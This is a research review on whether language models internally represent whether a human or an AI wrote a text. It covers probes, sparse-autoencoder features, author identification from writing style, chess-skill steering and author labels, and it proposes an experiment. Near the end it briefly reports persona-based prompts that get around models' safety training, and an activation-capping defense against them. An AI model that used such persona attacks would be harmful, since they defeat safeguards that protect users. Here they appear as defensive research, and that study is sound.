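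Laubrock then trained several copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations and gave some of them the missing examples, 1,994 judgments about who had written a German news text. With correct labels, $d'$ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, while random labels left both near zero. On the chats, correct labels gave a $d'$ of −0.58, worse than random labels did. Probes on the correctly trained copies still separated human from AI chats about as well as before. The model had learned clues from the news texts and applied them to the chats, where they pointed to the wrong author.

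An experiment by Laubrock bears on how much weight models give to what a prompt says about authorship. The models were told that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, changing the figure from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16. The base models multiplied them by only about 1.2 to 4, while five of the six post-trained models multiplied them by about 39 to more than 50,000. The post-trained models gave more extreme odds in general, and the size of the effect depended on the wording. Still, if base models respond to a label such as "written by a human" in the same way, they will give it less weight than the worked example for the predictor assumed.

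### One direction or several

The results of Quaremba and colleagues suggest that one direction separates AI from human text across many kinds of writing, but Laubrock concludes that there is no such direction. In the two Gemma models and Qwen3, a probe trained on the newspaper segments rated human chats as more machine-like than AI chats, with a $d'$ of about −0.5. The newspaper and chat directions had a cosine of about −0.2, where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. Probes trained on the chats transferred only weakly to the newspaper segments, with a $d'$ of 0.37 to 0.87.

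Laubrock's evidence shows that the direction a probe learns from news does not work on chats, but a different direction might still work on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two features vary equally from text to text. AI news articles score 3 higher than human ones on feature A and 1 higher on feature B. AI chats score 1 lower than human ones on A and 2 higher on B. A probe trained on news relies mostly on A, so it scores AI chats about 0.3 lower than human ones when it should score them higher. Feature B alone would work for both kinds of text. A better search for a common direction would train one probe on several kinds of writing and test it on a kind left out of the training.

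Moderate similarity between directions is weak evidence of a shared direction. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. In one of Laubrock's comparisons, the range covering 95% of random directions extended to a cosine similarity of 0.43. A claim of moderate similarity therefore needs to include the similarity expected by chance.

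The two studies are also compatible. Quaremba and colleagues trained and tested probes on different subsets of the same benchmark, while Laubrock trained them on newspaper prose and tested them on 25-word messages in which an AI imitated a student in a group chat. Language was probably not the problem, since the probes in the benchmark of social media posts transferred well to German. In Laubrock's training study, what the model learned from news carried over to textbook summaries and failed only on the chats. So there may be a direction that works for much ordinary AI prose but fails when the prompt asks for a very different style.

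The reversal is also a property of the texts. Classifiers trained only on the words or letter sequences of the news articles swapped the human and AI labels on the chats too.

### Features with a readable meaning

A probe's direction is a list of numbers that nobody can read. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to break it down. This is a second network that approximates a model's activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary:

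$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Each direction is called a feature, and $f_i$ measures how active it is. Training keeps all but a few features at zero for any one token, so features tend to have narrower meanings than the original activations.

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) applied ready-made autoencoders to Google's Gemma-2-2B. They added up each feature's activity over a text and tested how well a simple cut-off on that total separated human from AI text. To interpret the features that separated them best, they read the texts that activated those features most, and had GPT-4o describe how the model's writing changed when they turned a feature up. The table shows some results from layer 16.

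| Feature | Where it helps | What it appears to track |
|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Many domains | Excessive complexity |
| 4645 | Many domains | Assertive claims |
| 6587 | Many domains | Wordy introductions |
| 8264 | Mainly GPT-3.5 and later | Repeated ideas |
| 12390 | arXiv | Overcomplicated syntax |
| 6513 | Finance | Excessive detail |
| 4560 | Reddit | Speculative connections |
| 4773 | Wikipedia | Invented facts |

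These features describe habits of style and content, not AI authorship itself, and those in the upper half of the table fairly describe a long-winded chatbot. A probe could combine several of these habits into a fairly general direction, but that direction would fail on a model that wrote briefly and casually. Kuznetsov and colleagues did find student essays and restaurant reviews the hardest to classify, which they attribute to prompts that lead models to write more like people.

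Features 3608 and 4645 may track more than the Assistant's style. They did worse than guessing on text by T0 and Flan, two older families of models, but the paper reports that these general features work best on text by OPT, a family of base models. That would be surprising if they tracked only habits from post-training, though the collection combines datasets with different formatting, which could have helped them.

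The names of the features can also mislead. A public catalogue links feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and 4645 to words about diabetes. Feature 1416 helps with detection in how-to articles, and turning it up seemed to make the model's explanations more philosophical or metaphorical. But the texts that activated it most were missing formulas because of data-processing errors. Someone who read only the description would think the feature tracked how AI explains things.

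### Three conditions for an author-type variable

For a direction in the activations to count as a variable for author type, of the kind that matters for the proposal to ask a predictor only for human writing, it should meet three conditions:

- **It generalises.** The same direction separates AI from human text across subjects, styles and generators. Otherwise it may only track a style.
- **Base models have it.** Otherwise post-training may have created it, and it would reveal little about a pure predictor.
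- **Altering it changes predictions.** If a researcher moves the activations towards "AI", the model should predict the text that an AI author would write next.

| Study | Generalises | In base models | Altering it changes predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaremba and colleagues | Partly, between subsets of a benchmark | Probably | Not tested |
| Laubrock | No, the news direction reverses on chats | Yes, as separate directions | Some answers change, in the wrong direction |
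| Kuznetsov and colleagues | Partly, but some older generators are exceptions | Probably | Style changes, not clearly author type |

The evidence is strongest for base models. Laubrock's probes worked in all six base models, though word frequencies could explain the result. Quaremba and colleagues probably also probed a base model, since they call it Llama-3-8B and name the Instruct version separately where they use it. Kuznetsov and colleagues likewise name plain Gemma-2-2B, which suggests the base model.

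The weakest evidence is that moving activations along this direction changes what the model does. Laubrock moved them towards "AI" at the point where the model gives its answer. In 6 of 17 tests, this affected the answer more than nearly all the comparison directions did, but in all six it made the answer "human" more likely. These were the tests in which the model already ranked the texts in the wrong order. Since Laubrock had calculated the direction from activations at the same point, the experiment largely repeats the finding that the ranking was wrong. It also concerns an answer about authorship, whereas the proposal depends on how the model continues a document.

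The authorship vector in the chat version of Llama-3-8B affects the model's answers much more clearly, but it distinguishes the model's own writing from someone else's, not AI writing from human writing.

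## Whether knowledge of the author steers what a model writes

A model that identifies the author of a passage could use that knowledge to predict the next paragraph. Most of the evidence so far concerns particular people rather than humans and AI systems in general, and much of it comes from informal tests.

### Naming the author of an unpublished draft

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words from an unpublished draft of a column about a Ukrainian television series into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. Claude named Piper, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, two other well-known writers. Piper used a private chat with memory turned off, she writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She got the same answer through Anthropic's programming interface, and so did a friend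 on his own computer.

A political column is close to what Piper normally publishes, but Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from part of a fantasy novel. The models' explanations were often nonsense. ChatGPT, for example, also identified her from the college essay, but its explanation was that the writer was clearly someone who would end up explaining complex policy ideas.

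When given passages by friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, Claude failed to identify the writers. For one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members, one of them Piper. She thinks friends pick up each other's habits. A reader of The Argument suggested instead that Piper is a good guess in such tests because she is known for asking models to guess authors. Another reader at first got other names, most of which came from a list of writers in the reader's own settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

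Patrick Stevens, who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, repeated the test on himself in *Claude knows who you are*. Claude reliably named him from a newly written description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he suspects he had never written about before Claude's training data ended. His prompt said that Claude had recognised his published writing before, which narrows the field to people who publish and experiment with Claude. But Claude did not name him when given the prompt without the passage, so at least in his case, it can't have been only guessing people who run such tests. Claude also recognised another writer from a long extract of a blog post, but not from much shorter ones.

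It is easy to read too much into these tests, because the people who ran them had published writing for the model to learn from, and people whom Claude fails to recognise have less reason to write about it. One person reported four successes in eight texts and attributed them mostly to the subject matter. More systematic tests, such as those by Desai and colleagues, support the basic finding. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models picked the right author of a short scientific text 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

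### Base models and personal traits

Base models can also name authors without being asked a question. The essayist Gwern Branwen pasted one of his new comments into base GPT-4, added a date and the word "Author:", and the model filled in his name. This was an easy case, since he had posted more than 11,000 comments on one forum. Someone else did the same with a post by the blogger Dynomight and base Llama 3.1-405B, which produced "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The blogger suspects the extra letters came from an old subscription form on the site that used the same spelling.

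Branwen's website collects such reports in its "truesight (stylometry)" directory, named after a slang term for the ability. The directory also lists earlier work on personal traits, such as *Beyond Memorization* by Staab and colleagues (2023), which is about language models violating people's privacy through inference. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a dashboard that shows a chatbot's running estimate of its user's age, gender and education. A probe reads these estimates from the model's activations. They could be wrong, especially for women. The probe classified one woman who had asked for camping ideas as a man with some schooling. One version of the dashboard lets users change the chatbot's internal model of them.

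Being able to name an author doesn't mean a model will write like that author, but one report about GPT-4's base version suggests a connection. A user formatted a personal essay as a blog post and asked the model for several continuations. One was a second post listing the writer's supposed beliefs, including some unusual ones that the user did hold and did not think the essay had hinted at. But the list also included beliefs the user did not hold, and the continuations missed the user's main interest, AI. Some of the matches may be luck, since there were several continuations to choose from and no comparison.

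### Chess players as authors

Chess offers much better evidence, because players have numerical ratings and a program can score their moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on the text of 16 million online games. The models learned only to predict the next character of the game record and had no post-training.

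The record did not include the players' ratings, but the models learned to estimate them. A probe on the larger model's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on the same network with random weights reached 69.3%, so some of this information is available without training the network.

Karvonen then altered the estimate. One method was to average the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtract the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and add the difference to its activations as it played. The table shows how often the larger model beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program, over 5,000 games.

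| Start of the game | Unaltered | Pushed towards strong players | Pushed towards weak players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row is the more interesting one. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like the play of beginners, so the model predicts that more bad moves will follow. Pushing the estimate back up made it win 2.6 times as often, although the moves on the record were just as bad as before. The fall from 69.6% to 11.9% is weaker evidence, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. (It did still make legal moves more than 98% of the time.)

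So a predictor can estimate what kind of player produced the text so far, and that estimate can change what it writes next. The random moves are also a small example of the problem with asking only for human writing. Misleading evidence in the context led the model to imitate a weaker player, even though it could play better.

Karvonen's model had to infer skill from the moves, but Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players, receives their rating category as a separate input along with the board position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) kept the position fixed and changed only the rating. In the positions they studied, Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time when the players' rating was set to below 1200, and 89.4% of the time when it was set to 1800 to 1999.

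The gap is that large partly because the researchers picked positions where the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. More surprisingly, probes trained for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating. Maia-2 still represented the threat when imitating a beginner who would miss it. Turning up internal features related to these concepts raised the weakest group's accuracy to 42.7%, while random changes raised it only to 16.3%.

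A label can therefore change which author a model imitates without erasing other information in the model. By analogy, a language model told that a human wrote a document might write like a human while still representing signs of an AI author. But Maia-2's label has advantages over a statement that a human wrote the document. The network uses the rating at every stage of its main computation, and it evaluates one position at a time, with no earlier moves that could contradict the rating. When a statement appears at the top of a long document, all the text below it also influences the model's predictions and could contradict it.

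### Telling a model that the author is human

No published experiment on base or assistant-tuned models appears to have held a writing task fixed, changed only "written by a human" to "written by an AI", and measured the difference in the resulting text. Even comparisons of ordinary prompts are rare. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, found nine papers that used more than one kind of prompt, and none focused on how the language of the output differed between prompts.

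Several experiments come close, though each changes or measures something else.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) varies only the author label, but it measures judgments rather than writing. Human and AI judges compared stylistic exercises by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by GPT-4 and chose the one that better matched a given style. The labels were correct, swapped or missing. Both groups chose a text more often when it was labelled as human, and the effect was stronger for the AI models. This shows that models react to author labels, but not that they would write differently under one, since a model could prefer human authors without being able to imitate them.

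When Bao, Ren and colleagues introduced a passage as the work of an AI assistant, a base model assigned it different probabilities. Such an introduction is closer to what a predictor would need, but the model was only scoring existing text, not writing.

In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, GPT-4.5 did have to write, and a detailed persona made it far more convincing than a bare instruction to seem human. But the tests were short chats with a model instructed to deceive, so they provide little evidence about documents with an author's name at the top.

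Asking a model for a particular style changes the surface of its text more reliably than its underlying habits. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* that ChatGPT adapted its style to the type of text requested, but varied less between types than people do and preferred nouns to verbs. According to *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, earlier studies suggest that simple prompts with a few writing samples often fail to capture an individual's style, although some models imitate better than others and some authors are easier to imitate.

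An imitation may still mislead a model about who the author is. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, Hanania reports that Opus 4.7 recognised his writing on a subject he had never published on. He then had it write articles in his style, using his topics and arguments. In someone else's quick check, Opus 4.7 seemed to attribute Claude's imitations to Hanania too. A label naming a person could therefore change a model's guess about who wrote a text without settling whether a human wrote it.

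The named author can also differ from the author of the text the model is given to continue. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) tests this with models trained to imitate 30 authors of classic books. The researchers name one author but start the text with five words by another, and they test every combination of the 30. In one sample where Jack London was the named author, all four style classifiers attributed the continuation to him. But five words are very little evidence against a label, and the proposal to ask only for human writing would work only if the label still affected the writing after several pages.

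### Labels during training

Developers of translation systems have used a kind of author-type label for years. They often create extra training data by back-translation, in which a program translates real sentences from the target language into the source language. The model then trains to recover the real sentences from the machine-written ones. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports that translation improved when each example began with a tag identifying its source, and that separate tags for different sources worked better than a single shared one.

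A translation model can also infer whether a sentence has already been translated. In *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a model translating from French to English first had to output a tag for each sentence's original language. It tagged 89.4% of sentences originally written in French as native French, but only 51% of those that people had translated into French. People wrote all of these sentences, so the model can't have relied only on machine translation errors.

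These results make the proposal to train a predictor with accurate metadata more plausible, since even a simple tag can make a model treat synthetic text differently. But the tags on back-translated data describe a sentence the model reads, while a predictor's label would have to determine the kind of text it writes, over pages rather than a single sentence.

### Steering between the Assistant and other characters

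Instead of labeling the author, researchers can alter a model's activations as it writes, which is called steering. Nobody seems to have steered a long continuation along a direction shown to represent human or AI authorship. Laubrock steered along such a direction but measured only the model's answer to a question about authorship.

The closest experiments concern the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, three chat models first played up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The researchers averaged each model's activations in these roles and subtracted the result from its average activations as the ordinary Assistant, which gave a direction that points towards the Assistant.

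They then gave the models professional roles and asked questions such as "What is your name?" The unaltered Qwen 3 32B said it was a language model even when told to be a software debugger. After a push away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, with more than ten years of experience. But pushing a model away from the Assistant does not necessarily make it write as a human. The same kind of push made Gemma 2 27B invent mostly nonhuman characters, while Llama 3.3 70B was about equally likely to adopt a human or nonhuman persona. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

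The results from base models are more informative. The researchers took the direction from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, applied it to the base versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" 400 times for each strength of push. Pushing towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants in the completions. In a base model, this direction seems to lead to helpful people and to become associated with AI only later, in post-training, so pushing a predictor away from it would make the author less helpful but not more human.

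*Many Are My Names* (2026) finds a similar overlap between characters and genres. Turning up certain internal features moved a model between the Assistant and role-play characters, and so did turning up features associated with stories. The researchers suggest that a model may distinguish the Assistant from role-play partly through the same mechanisms that distinguish the Assistant from fiction. If so, steering that appears to change the author may have changed the genre instead.

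Features that help detect AI text mostly affect style. When Kuznetsov and colleagues turned such features up, Gemma-2-2B's writing became wordier and more complex. They increased each feature at every token, whereas in real text it is active at only a few, so the result may exaggerate or distort its normal role. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) learns a single vector that helps separate AI from human text, and examines how it changes Llama-3-8B's next-token predictions. The words whose scores changed most differently between AI and human text included "subsequently", "aforementioned" and "plethora", which again suggests formal style.

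### Whether the effect of a label lasts

*The Assistant Axis* also measured how a model's character changes over a conversation. Simulated users talked to each model for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis.

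This may mean that recent text matters more than a description given at the start. However, each message also depended on the conversation before it, and these chats contained no author label. They also differ from continuing a document, where no user interrupts and the most recent text is the predictor's own.

### A test that would separate the explanations

The words "written by a human" could affect a continuation in several ways. They might change only its style, so that the model writes a few typos and fewer lists but otherwise predicts what an AI would say. They might change the kind of author the model predicts, which should also affect what the text claims, what its author knows and what mistakes it contains. Or they might work for a few paragraphs and then lose their effect as the model reads its own output. The Bayesian argument predicts this last result for a model that recognises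 machine text better than it imitates people.

To distinguish these effects, researchers would first need a way to read author type from a model's activations. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes several ways to calculate a direction from human to AI text. Unless that direction generalises and also exists in base models, the experiment might only track formal prose.

The researchers would then give a model the same openings with a human label, an AI label, no label, or an irrelevant label of the same length. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) uses a similarly small change, a single line stating which company's model a chatbot is, but measures the model's associations rather than its writing. The researchers could let each continuation run to 3,000 tokens and take a reading of author type every 250. Readings from long human documents would provide a baseline, because a person's style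 can also shift significantly within a text, as *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* shows.

Readings from freely written continuations would not be enough, because each label would lead to a different text. The researchers should therefore also show the model one fixed continuation under every label. This would separate a label that the model has stopped using from one that other evidence has outweighed. In the earlier worked example, the human label divided the odds of an AI author by 100, and each AI-like paragraph multiplied them by three:

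| | Probability of an AI author with the label | Without the label | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paragraphs | 5% | 84% | 100 |
| After five paragraphs | 93% | 99.9% | 100 |

The label still changes the odds by a factor of 100, as it did before, even though the gap in probability shrinks from 79 percentage points to 7. If the model had stopped using the label, the odds ratio would fall towards 1. A probe's score before conversion to a probability is on the log-odds scale, so the researchers should compare those scores.

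The last step is to alter the representation partway through, in both directions, and measure what the model writes next. Random changes of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from simply disrupting the model. The measurements also need to cover more than style. Chess would again be useful, because a game record contains almost no prose. If a model writes human-strength moves under a human label and much stronger ones under an AI label, the label has changed the kind of player it predicts.

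| Effect of the label | Style | Content, such as chess moves | Author-type readings | Altering the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface style only | Changes | Stays the same | Differ little between labels | Has little effect on content |
| Different author | Changes | Changes | Differ throughout | Changes content as well as style |
| Fading effect | Changes at first | Changes at first | Move towards AI, or stop depending on the label | Restores the effect late in the text |

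A method from *The Assistant Axis* could test the fading effect directly. To keep chat models close to the Assistant, the researchers set a minimum for their position on the axis. If $h$ is the model's activations, $v$ a direction of length 1 and $\tau$ the minimum, the new activations are

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

If the reading $h\cdot v$ is 0.5 and the minimum is 2, the method adds 1.5 along $v$. If the reading is already above 2, nothing changes. Applied to several layers at once, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safety training, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

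The same rule could stop a predictor's reading along a human-authorship direction from falling below its value just after the label. If the continuation then stayed human-like for thousands of tokens, the drift into machine prose would depend on the model's estimate of the author. If the drift still happened, the model would either be getting information about the author from somewhere else or just be copying the style of its last few paragraphs.
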